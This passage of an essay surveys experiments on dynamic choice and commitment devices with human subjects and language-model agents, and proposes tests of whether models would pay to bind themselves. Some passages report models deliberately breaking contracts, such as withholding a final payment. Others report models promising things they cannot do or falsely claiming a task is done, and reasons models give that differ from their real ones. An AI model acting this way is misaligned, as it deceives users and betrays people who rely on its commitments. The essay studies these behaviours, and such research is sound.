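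The effect can be large. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) gave subjects hypothetical choices of this kind. About 54% chose a 75% chance of £30 over a certain £18. When both chances were divided by five, 88% chose a 15% chance of £30 over a 20% chance of £18.

Suppose Ruth has both preferences about £30 and £50. She enters a draw with a 25% chance of getting through. If she gets through, she can take £30 or gamble on an 80% chance of £50. Before the draw, gambling gives her a 20% chance of £50 overall, and taking the money gives her a 25% chance of £30, so she plans to gamble. Once she is through, she is choosing between a certain £30 and an 80% chance of £50, and she takes the £30.

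In a standard model, such people weight probabilities unevenly. Suppose Ruth values money at face value but treats an 80% chance as if it were 55%, a 25% chance as 28% and a 20% chance as 25%. Before the draw, planning to gamble is worth 0.25 × £50 = £12.50 to her, and planning to take the money is worth 0.28 × £30 = £8.40. After the draw, gambling is worth 0.55 × £50 = £27.50, less than the £30 on offer. Before the draw, Ruth would therefore pay up to £4.10 for a contract that forced her to gamble if she were sophisticated, and nothing if she were naive.

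An expected-utility maximiser would not pay for a contract here, just as it would not pay for one to carry an umbrella in the rain. Unlike Nora's payment for the gym, Ruth's comes from conditioning on what she observes. Once she is through, she drops the 75% chance of failure from her calculation. An updateless Ruth with the same unusual weights would keep it in, gamble as planned and offer nothing for the contract.

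### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina argued that people like Ruth needn't drop it either. The case against them assumes that when they reach a choice, they treat the rest of the tree as a new problem. Machina rejects this assumption in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). As Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, he thinks of a risk someone has survived as consumed, "rather than gone in the sense of irrelevant". A risk Ruth ran a minute ago can affect which risks she wants now, just as what you had for lunch can affect what you want for dinner. If she still counts that risk after getting through it, she compares a 20% chance of £50 with a 25% chance of £30, and she gambles.

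Lotito treats this as essentially the resolute choice that McClennen defends, in a different formalism. It also matches updateless choice in Ruth's tree, but the two differ when Omega asks for $100 after tails. Someone using Machina's formula holds fixed whatever they would have received on the branches that didn't happen, and compares only the options still open. An expected-utility maximiser who used it would count the heads branch in full, see that paying costs $100 on tails without changing the payoff on heads, and refuse. Before the toss, they would still want a contract to pay. An updateless agent pays because it lets the payoff on heads vary with its policy. Machina was writing about ordinary gambles, where the payoff on one branch doesn't depend on what the person would do on another.

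His proposal shares a difficulty with updateless choice, which is deciding where to start counting risks. Ruth has survived many risks besides this draw, and the answer may depend on which of them she includes. Philosophers also still disagree about whether she has anything to fix. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people care about the riskiness of their prospects for its own sake, doing badly in trees like this one can't show that they are irrational. This argument defends Ruth's preferences but leaves open which option she will take.

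### Deciding before the draw and after it

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) compared people who had to commit before a draw with people who chose only after getting through it. Both groups faced the same gamble for real money. Under a principle they call timing independence, the two groups should choose alike. A resolute Ruth conforms to it because she gambles either way. A naive or sophisticated Ruth would gamble if she had to commit in advance but take the sure money if she chose after the draw.

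They found that people violated the principle, so at least some people would choose differently if they could bind themselves. But different people faced the different versions, so the experiment can't show who would have changed their plans, or how many of them would have expected to. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* reports that the principle also fails when experimenters ask people how much they value the problems.

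The 2010 experiment by Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer tested Machina's idea more directly. Of its 377 subjects, 48 chose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. The others first went through a stage that gave them a 25% chance of reaching the same choice, either by picking one square on a screen or by picking six in a row without hitting the losing one. Each subject made one choice for real money, because paying for several choices would have turned them into parts of a larger tree.

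Of the 96 subjects who survived the first stage, 50% gambled, compared with 56% of those who chose straight away. If people count the risks they have already borne, the survivors should have gambled more. At the 95% confidence level, surviving could have raised the share of gamblers by at most about 11 percentage points. The same subjects' hypothetical answers had moved by about 35 points when the chances shrank, so few of them can have been reasoning as Machina suggests.

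Cubitt and colleagues considered whether survivors might have become cautious because they felt they shouldn't push their luck, which would have hidden the effect. But only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned the past when explaining it, and the reasons people gave didn't vary with what had happened to them earlier.

### What a bid adds to a choice

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) asked people to bid for the right to play each decision tree. It would be simpler to ask people what they plan and then see whether they do it, but Hey and Lotito explain why this doesn't work well. If the answer has no consequences, people have no incentive to give it honestly, and the question may prompt them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't have. If the answer binds them, they are no longer deciding in stages.

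Their trees include Ruth's draw and a version in which she must choose before the draw. A third version lets her swap the draw, before it takes place, for a gamble that pays £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. This gamble pays exactly £1 more, whatever happens, than entering the draw and taking the £30. With the weights given above, the three types would behave as follows.

| Ruth's type | Bid if she chooses before the draw | Bid if she chooses after it | Bid with the way out | What she does with the way out |
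|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | £12.50 | £12.50 | £12.50 | Declines it, then takes the £30 |
| Sophisticated | £12.50 | £8.40 | £9.40 | Accepts it |
| Resolute | £12.50 | £12.50 | £12.50 | Declines it, then gambles |

Without the way out, a naive Ruth and a sophisticated Ruth both take the £30 after the draw, but the sophisticated one bids less because she knows what she will do. A naive Ruth and a resolute Ruth bid the same but choose differently. With the way out, all three can be told apart by choice alone, though it costs the naive Ruth £1 in every outcome.

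The gap between the sophisticated Ruth's first two bids is £4.10, which is also the most she would pay for the contract. A tester can therefore measure demand for commitment without offering anyone a commitment device. This avoids the problem with the gym members, who tended to sign whatever the experimenter offered them, although people can also make mistakes when they bid.

Fifty students at the University of York bid for twelve trees, which came in three sets with different stakes. They had 15 minutes to study each set, could practise as often as they liked, and then played all twelve trees. Each group of five took part in an auction for one tree, in which the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and received whatever he or she had won in that tree. Under this rule, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the tree is worth to them.

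Hey and Lotito then fitted a probability-weighting model with random errors to each student's 24 bids and decisions. They fitted it separately for a naive, a sophisticated and a resolute student, and picked the type that fitted best. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and only 5 as sophisticated. Of the 28 whose weights departed clearly from expected utility, they classified 15 as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated.

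Some of these labels are unreliable. Hey and Lotito note that people in such experiments give different answers to the same question 25–35% of the time, and 24 answers are few given that much noise. Under one version of the model, their first student was 63% likely to be naive and 31% likely to be sophisticated. The incentives were also weak, since any given tree had a 1 in 12 chance of coming up for auction and only one student in five then kept the winnings. Hey and Lotito also secretly fixed the result of the draw so they could see what everyone would do after it, and they admit this was deception.

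### Dividing forty euros

A later experiment used a simpler task and got quite different shares. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave each of 71 subjects in Rome €40 to divide between left and right. Chance picked a side, the subject divided the money on that side between two outcomes, and chance picked one of them. Each subject did this 27 times with different probabilities and received the winnings from one round.

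If the odds are 60 to 40 at both stages, Hey and Panaccione calculate that the best overall plan for one moderately risk-averse person with uneven weights is to put €25.55 of the original €40 on the likelier side, and then €18.33 of that on the likelier of the two outcomes. A resolute person follows this plan. A naive person also starts with €25.55 but then divides it evenly, because an even split looks best for a 60–40 gamble on its own. A sophisticated person foresees that even split and divides the original €40 evenly too. The experiment also allowed for myopic people, who treat the first stage as though it were the last.

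The best-fitting type was resolute for 55% of subjects, sophisticated for 23%, naive for 13% and myopic for 10%. (The working paper's conclusion swaps the last two figures.) But for 35 of the 71 subjects, no type fitted significantly better than the rest. Of the 35 subjects who clearly departed from expected utility, 24 were resolute. *Dynamic decision making* (Hey and Panaccione, 2011), the published version, also reports a resolute majority.

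Hey and Panaccione tested their method on simulated subjects. It classified naive and resolute subjects correctly every time but misclassified myopic ones 30% of the time. The simulated subjects followed the assumed model, but real ones may not.

The share of naive people fell from half in York to about an eighth in Rome. The labels probably depend a good deal on the task, since a fixed trait that both experiments measured well would be unlikely to vary this much. The resolute majority is also hard to reconcile with the survivors in Nottingham, who showed no sign of sticking to a plan that took earlier risks into account. One difference is that those survivors chose once, while the students in York had plenty of time to practise. Hey and Lotito, who were surprised to find so many resolute students, suggest that the students used the time to work out a strategy and saw that it was better to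 keep to it. If that is right, a tester who gives people longer to think will find more of them resolute.

### Plans that people keep

A person who never revises a plan may have had no conflict to resolve. Tom, for example, is neutral about risk. Before the draw, he values the gamble in Ruth's tree at £10 and the sure money at £7.50. After it, he values them at £40 and £30. He therefore plans to gamble and does so, and he bids £10 whether he has to choose before the draw or after it. Tom is updateful and needed no resolve, but his behaviour looks the same as that of someone who kept to a plan.

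Tom may be consistent without having a plan. In the Rome experiment, someone who always divided money in proportion to the odds would put €24 on the likelier side and then €14.40 on the likelier outcome. Those amounts are also the best overall plan for one kind of expected-utility maximiser. Hey and Panaccione point out that they can't distinguish the two from their data.

A tester can separate Tom from a resolute or updateless Ruth by offering the £30 and the 80% chance of £50 with no draw beforehand. Tom gambles again, while both Ruths take the £30. To separate the two Ruths, the tester needs a surprise, as with Omega. If Ruth hears about the draw only after getting through it, she gambles only if she is updateless. The York and Rome experiments didn't include such a surprise, so "resolute" there covers both types. It isn't clear what Machina's reasoning implies for someone who didn't know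 she was running a risk, and so never bore it in his sense.

*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, a newer paper by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, deals with part of this problem by putting expected-utility maximisers in a separate category from myopic, resolute and sophisticated people. The experiment also uses a two-stage division of money, but the subjects don't know the exact odds, and one group plays for money while another doesn't.

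### Plans that people revise

Revisions are better evidence of updateful choice, because an updateless agent would revise only by mistake. But mistakes are common. If people make a mistake 15% of the time in each of two identical choices, about a quarter of them will appear to change their minds. Half of these changes would be towards the sure money and half away from it, so a tester can check whether more changes go in one direction than the other.

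That check fails if people make more errors in one choice than in the other. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* reports the economist Graham Loomes's argument that they do, because a 20% chance of £50 and a 25% chance of £30 are closer in value than the options after the draw. Suppose someone prefers the sure £30 throughout, but errs 35% of the time before the draw and 5% of the time after it. She will plan to gamble and then take the money 33% of the time, and do the reverse only 3% of the time. She looks much like a naive Ruth, even though her preferences never conflicted. Errors of this kind can't explain everything, because they pull choices towards an even split, whereas Cubitt and colleagues saw the share of risky choices rise from 54% to 88%.

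People may also revise their plans because they have learned something. Lotito's definition of dynamic inconsistency excludes changes of plan that result from new information. When the odds are known, getting through the draw gives Ruth no information that her plan hadn't allowed for. When they are unknown, the first draw may be evidence about the second, and a change of plan can be sensible or can result from misreading that evidence. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, which again sorts people into resolute, naive and sophisticated, rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of its subjects.

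Other apparent revisions may arise because the subject never saw the tree as the experimenter drew it. Ruth has to multiply 25% by 80% to see that her plan gives her a 20% chance of £50. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, a study in which the same people faced several versions of such problems, finds that whether they combine chances in this way depends a good deal on the size of the probabilities. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues more generally that consistency concerns the contingencies a person has in mind, rather than those a theorist selects. If Ruth entered the draw without thinking about what she would do if she got through, she had no plan to revise when she took the £30.

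## Language-model agents that sign contracts and take bets

A language model, a program that learns from text how to produce more of it, can write its plan down before it acts, whereas a tester who watches Ruth has to guess whether she ever had one. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models declare how they would organise a long task, then compared this with what they did. When the models used a generic method of planning first and then acting step by step, they kept to the declared structure in only 22–45% of runs across three benchmarks.

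An updateless agent might also have departed from these plans. The models declared how they would organise the work, such as by following a fixed sequence of steps or searching among alternatives, but left most choices open. A run may also drift from its plan because the model loses track of it, rather than because it judges another act to be better.

A contract sets a clearer standard, and in several experiments from 2026 models negotiated contracts, signed them or had to carry them out.

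### Withholding the last payment

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, built ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a caterer agree on a contract and carry it out over eleven weeks of payments and deliveries. They tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. To study how the models carried out contracts separately from how they bargained, the researchers generated 180 contracts themselves and ran 4,860 games against programmed partners. One partner kept to the contract until it detected a breach by the model, then stopped dealing.

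Against this partner, the models broke the contract first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had all its goods. It earned 366 units on average, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract. Breaches remained common when the contracts were easier to satisfy. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

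ContractSim measures how well models perform a commitment, and its results provide little evidence about updating. Refusing to pay at the cash machine distinguishes an updateful hitchhiker from an updateless one, but both kinds of agent would withhold the last payment in ContractSim. The contract was already in place and the caterer couldn't read the customer's intentions, so the customer's policy about the last payment had no effect on whether it got its goods. Sajja and colleagues cite resolute choice as one reason to keep a contract, since others will then agree to deal with you, but in these games nobody's agreement depended on whether the customer would keep the contract. A device that held GPT-5.6 Sol to the contract would have left it about 22 units worse off, so it had no reason to accept one even for free.

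The breach rate also depended heavily on instructions. The original prompts told the models to maximise their own utility. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break the contract first, or gave them incentives such as repeated dealings, it fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

### Contracts that bind both sides

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied contracts that a third party enforces. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, pairs a model with a copy of itself on a board of coloured squares. Each player gives up a chip of the matching colour for every move, and scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left over. On 40 of the 80 boards, one player can reach the goal alone and the other needs its partner's chips. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they can break those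 promises. The six models tested included GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5. Wyse and colleagues report that contracts could raise joint results above those from ordinary trading.

In one version, a player can sign a contract to give up as many as 20 of its points when it reaches the goal. For a player that needs help, this is much like the notary's contract in the desert, which also binds the signer to pay on arrival. But signing is free and the contract can bind the partner too, so a signature doesn't show what a player would give up to constrain itself. The partner also sees the contract, so a player may sign only to make its promise credible. CT-Bench therefore measures whether models can use commitment devices well. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Get It Cooperating* that models could do so in a harvesting game.

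*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring demand for commitment. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played a seller and a buyer. The seller can spend $8,000 adapting a machine for the buyer, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. After that, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and a seller who foresees this won't adapt the machine. A binding option lets the buyer purchase at $15,000 or not at all. With a renegotiable option, the buyer can let the option lapse and make its own offer. The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

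| Terms | Seller adapted, people | Seller adapted, models |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |
| Binding option | 90.9% | 100% |

Each percentage for the models covers 288 games. The sellers judged the buyers correctly. When Yao and colleagues separately asked buyers what they would offer for an adapted machine, none offered more than $1,000. So these models can foresee another party's opportunism, and a sophisticated agent needs some of the same foresight about itself. But the models never chose between kinds of contract. A party that declined the one on offer earned nothing, so signing it didn't measure how much a model wanted to be bound.

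Lowering the option price from $15,000 to $11,000 would make the game measure the buyer's willingness to pay for commitment. At $15,000, the buyer earns $22,000 − $15,000 = $7,000 under the binding option. Under the renegotiable one, it gets an unadapted machine worth $10,000 for almost nothing, so it would lose about $3,000 by binding itself, while the seller would pay nearly $7,000 to have it bound. At $11,000, the buyer would earn $11,000 under the binding option, so it should pay about $1,000 to give up the right to renegotiate. An updateless buyer would also pay, to make its commitment credible, unless the seller could read its policy.

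### Promises and odds

A model can also promise something it has no means of doing. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. A chatbot without a scheduler won't run again until the user writes, so it can't send the reminder even if it agrees to. When the models had no tools and weren't told this, four small open-weight models (which anyone can download) made an impossible promise or claimed to have already done the task in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4%, though it also judged the responses. Even with the right tool available, every model sometimes made a promise without using it.

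This study measures whether a promise is possible at all, which has to be settled before asking about demand for commitment devices or about performance. A model that promises a reminder but ignores the scheduler resembles a naive agent, since it passes up a free device that would have let it keep its promise. Unlike a naive agent, though, the model never reaches the later choice where it could find that it prefers something else.

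Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about the probabilities of various stock returns, then calculated the profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and one or the other 0.8167. Staking a third of a unit on the fall, a third on the rise and a third against the combined event wins

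(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 ≈ 0.011

whatever happens. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

No model accepted a bet, and the main test put each question to a separate session. The profits show that forecasts made independently were inconsistent with each other, whereas a sequential money pump needs an agent that accepts one offer after another. Even a perfect score wouldn't reveal the agent's decision rule, because CDT, EDT and updateless agents can all have coherent forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also points out that coherence doesn't restrict which objective explains an agent's behaviour.

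Studies of models' time and risk preferences measure some of the preferences that would affect how much a model would pay for a commitment device. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) estimates how models trade money now against money later, and separately reports how consistent and how competent each model is at the task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between investments and found all of them risk-averse. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) draws on the distinction between naive and sophisticated agents, but measures how long a model waits for a reward. A tester needs estimates like these to rule out present bias (Nora's reason for wanting a device) or uneven weighting of probabilities (Ruth's reason) as the explanation for a model's choice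 of a device, but they don't show whether the model would pay for one.

### The missing experiment

Searches of preprints and the wider web in early October 2026 found no study that offers a language model a paid commitment device before a predictor problem. In the nearest work, researchers ask models which boxes they would take. An informal test from June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, found that all the major models it covered endorsed taking one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found the same in early 2026 with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 varied Newcomb-type problems and found that support for EDT over CDT averaged 84%.

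If these answers reflect how models decide, models won't pay for a commitment device in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, because they will leave the small box anyway. The transparent version is a better test, since CDT and EDT agents would both want the device there if they knew about the problem in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares count the resources that such precommitments can require against both theories, and a tester could check whether a model would spend them.

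The tester could also use a real predictor. In *Solving Newcomb's Paradox in Real Life*, a person plays the predictor and a model chooses the boxes. A more reliable predictor would run the model on the problem in advance and record what it does. But a model that knows this has good reason to suspect it is in the trial run, and even a slight suspicion can leave a CDT agent with no need for a lock, which could remove the demand the tester hoped to measure. A predictor that relied on the model's answers to other problems would avoid this.

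### What a fee means to a model

A model has no real money at stake in a conversation. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which tested whether models keep putting money into failing investments, acknowledges that its imaginary stakes may have led models to reason differently than they would if the consequences were real. Still, models can act on stated payoffs without being told to. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, sellers still adapted in every game with a binding option, but in none with a renegotiable one.

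A model may follow a rule about price instead of weighing the cost. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) gave sixteen models a budget for shopping. Some of them bought an attractive item every time when it cost less than the budget, but the purchase rate fell to 0.4% when it cost 20% more than the budget. If such a model has $1,000 to spend and will pay up to $1,000 for a contract, that maximum probably reflects the budget. Changing Omega's prize would help to check this. If the prize doubles to $20,000, a sophisticated updateful agent's maximum fee before the announced coin toss should rise from $4,950 to $9,950, provided the budget allows it.

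An agent might also pay a notary out of generosity. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), models divided a sum with a recipient who had no say, and Grok, Gemini and Llama agents frequently gave away most of it. To remove this motive, the tester could destroy the fee instead of giving it to the notary, and tell the model so in advance.

### Remembering the purchase and foreseeing the choice

A model may not know whether it will face a later choice. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely tell a model what persists after its turn ends. When the open-weight models had no means of doing what the user asked, giving them a short paragraph of facts about this cut their failures nearly in half. A tester should tell the model whether it will make the later choice and whether it will remember the device. If a fresh session makes the choice, the buyer is in much the same position as the wife in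 the Adversarial Offer, paying because of what someone else will do. If the same conversation continues, the model rereads the record of its purchase just before choosing, and may choose whatever seems consistent with it.

The fee a model would pay also depends on its forecast of its own behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, so there may well be a forecast to measure. It could be measured with the question in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which describes an ethical dilemma and asks the model to predict the probabilities its future self will give after reasoning step by step. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which has models predict their own behaviour, argues in its subtitle that what they say about themselves "is generic". A model with only a generic forecast would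 pay according to how it thinks agents usually behave, even if it behaves differently.

Errors in the forecast change the fee. Before the announced toss, an updateful agent that expects to pay Omega with probability r should offer (1 − r) × $4,950 for the contract. Andrews and Sarkar's guaranteed profit equals the smallest error that must remain in at least one of the stated probabilities. If r were wrong by 0.002, about the average for the most coherent model they tested, the fee would change by about $10. If r were wrong by 0.199, the average for the least coherent model, the fee would change by nearly $1,000. Those forecasts were about shares, and a model's forecasts about itself could be better or worse.

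### Wording, order and noise

Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments consistently, but that moving an option to another place in the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third option that was plainly worse could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts affect a model's choice only when it is close to indifferent. They can still distort measurements of willingness to pay, because the maximum fee is the price at which the buyer is indifferent.

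Evidence is mixed on how much a prompt's wording affects a model's answers. Fish and colleagues repeated their patience test with 36 versions of the prompt and found little difference. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, short system prompts had only a small effect on generosity, while elaborate ones changed it considerably. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant context could make forecasts ten times as incoherent. Results that hold across wordings in one task may not do so in another, so the tester would have to vary the wording of the commitment offer itself.

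Even with fixed wording, a model usually draws its answer at random from a weighted set. Suppose it must reply "buy" or "decline" in a single word, and its internal score for buying exceeds its score for declining by Δ. It then buys with probability

P(buy) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)),

where τ is a setting called temperature that controls the amount of noise. A model that leans against a worthless device, with Δ = −1, still buys it 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 2% of the time at 0.25. In a study of people, a take-up of 27% might suggest that a minority wanted the device. Here it comes from one model that doesn't want it. With an open-weight model, the tester can read Δ directly, and with others can repeat the offer many times and also offer the opposite contract. It also matters whether the model reasons before replying. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20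 models and report a contrast between the risky choices of reasoning models and those of conversational ones.

Repetition won't remove every inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rejects the hypothesis that models' intransitive choices are random slips around a single ranking, for every model and dataset it examines. Buchanan and Foster found almost no intransitivity, but their options differed only in return and risk. The other paper's data include moral dilemmas, which offer more grounds for comparison. A commitment device has a price, a chance of working and a loss of freedom, so choosing one may be more like the dilemmas. A model with circular preferences could lose money through a series of offers, as Alex did, whatever its attitude to evidence.

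### Problems the model has read about

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* suggests that one reason models agree is that they have probably read many discussions of Newcomb's problem. It also tests a version in which the million-dollar prize is reduced to $1,001. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box is then worth $990.99 and taking both is worth $1,010.01, so EDT and updateless agents should both take two. Of the six models that answered again, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. The question didn't state the predictor's accuracy, and with a perfect predictor one box is still better by a dollar, so some of the others may have reasoned correctly. But Grok worked out roughly the figures above and still took one box, so it seems to have remembered its conclusion rather than calculated it.

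The Latvian thesis used an algorithm to vary the themes and payoffs of its problems, so familiarity with the problems is a less likely explanation for its results. Its models did much better on questions about EDT (93.8%) than on questions about CDT (48.7%). That gap is a problem for testers, since a model may turn down a commitment device only because it can't work out what a CDT agent would do without one. Scoring competence separately, as Fish and colleagues do, would help.

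Yao and colleagues addressed familiarity by changing the numbers so that simple rules for when to adapt gave the wrong answer. When they set the option price so low that the buyer would purchase even an unadapted machine, adapting only added to the seller's costs, and no seller adapted. A tester could do the same with Omega by cutting the prize to $90. The policy of paying $100 on tails is then worth 0.5 × $90 − 0.5 × $100 = −$5, so no agent described here should pay, or buy a contract that makes it pay. A model that does either is probably repeating an answer from its training data.

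### Answers and acts

Nearly all the evidence about models' decision rules comes from asking the models. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons, and the shopping experiment in *Preference Is Not Permission* shows that a model's purchases can conflict with its own judgement. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

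Several groups now compare what models say with what they choose. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, look at whether the attribute a model says mattered most matches its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer preferences from a model's decisions and ask whether the model can describe them. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) checks whether the probabilities a model reports could belong to any rational agent that made the same choices.

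A tester could apply the same methods to commitment by asking a model the most it would pay for a commitment device, offering the device at prices above and below that figure, and observing what the model does with and without it. The choice would be stronger evidence if the device were real. For example, an agent that needs its budget to finish a task could have a tool that charges the budget and permanently removes the agent's access to the small box. The record of tool calls would show whether the agent had paid, regardless of what it said about Newcomb's problem.
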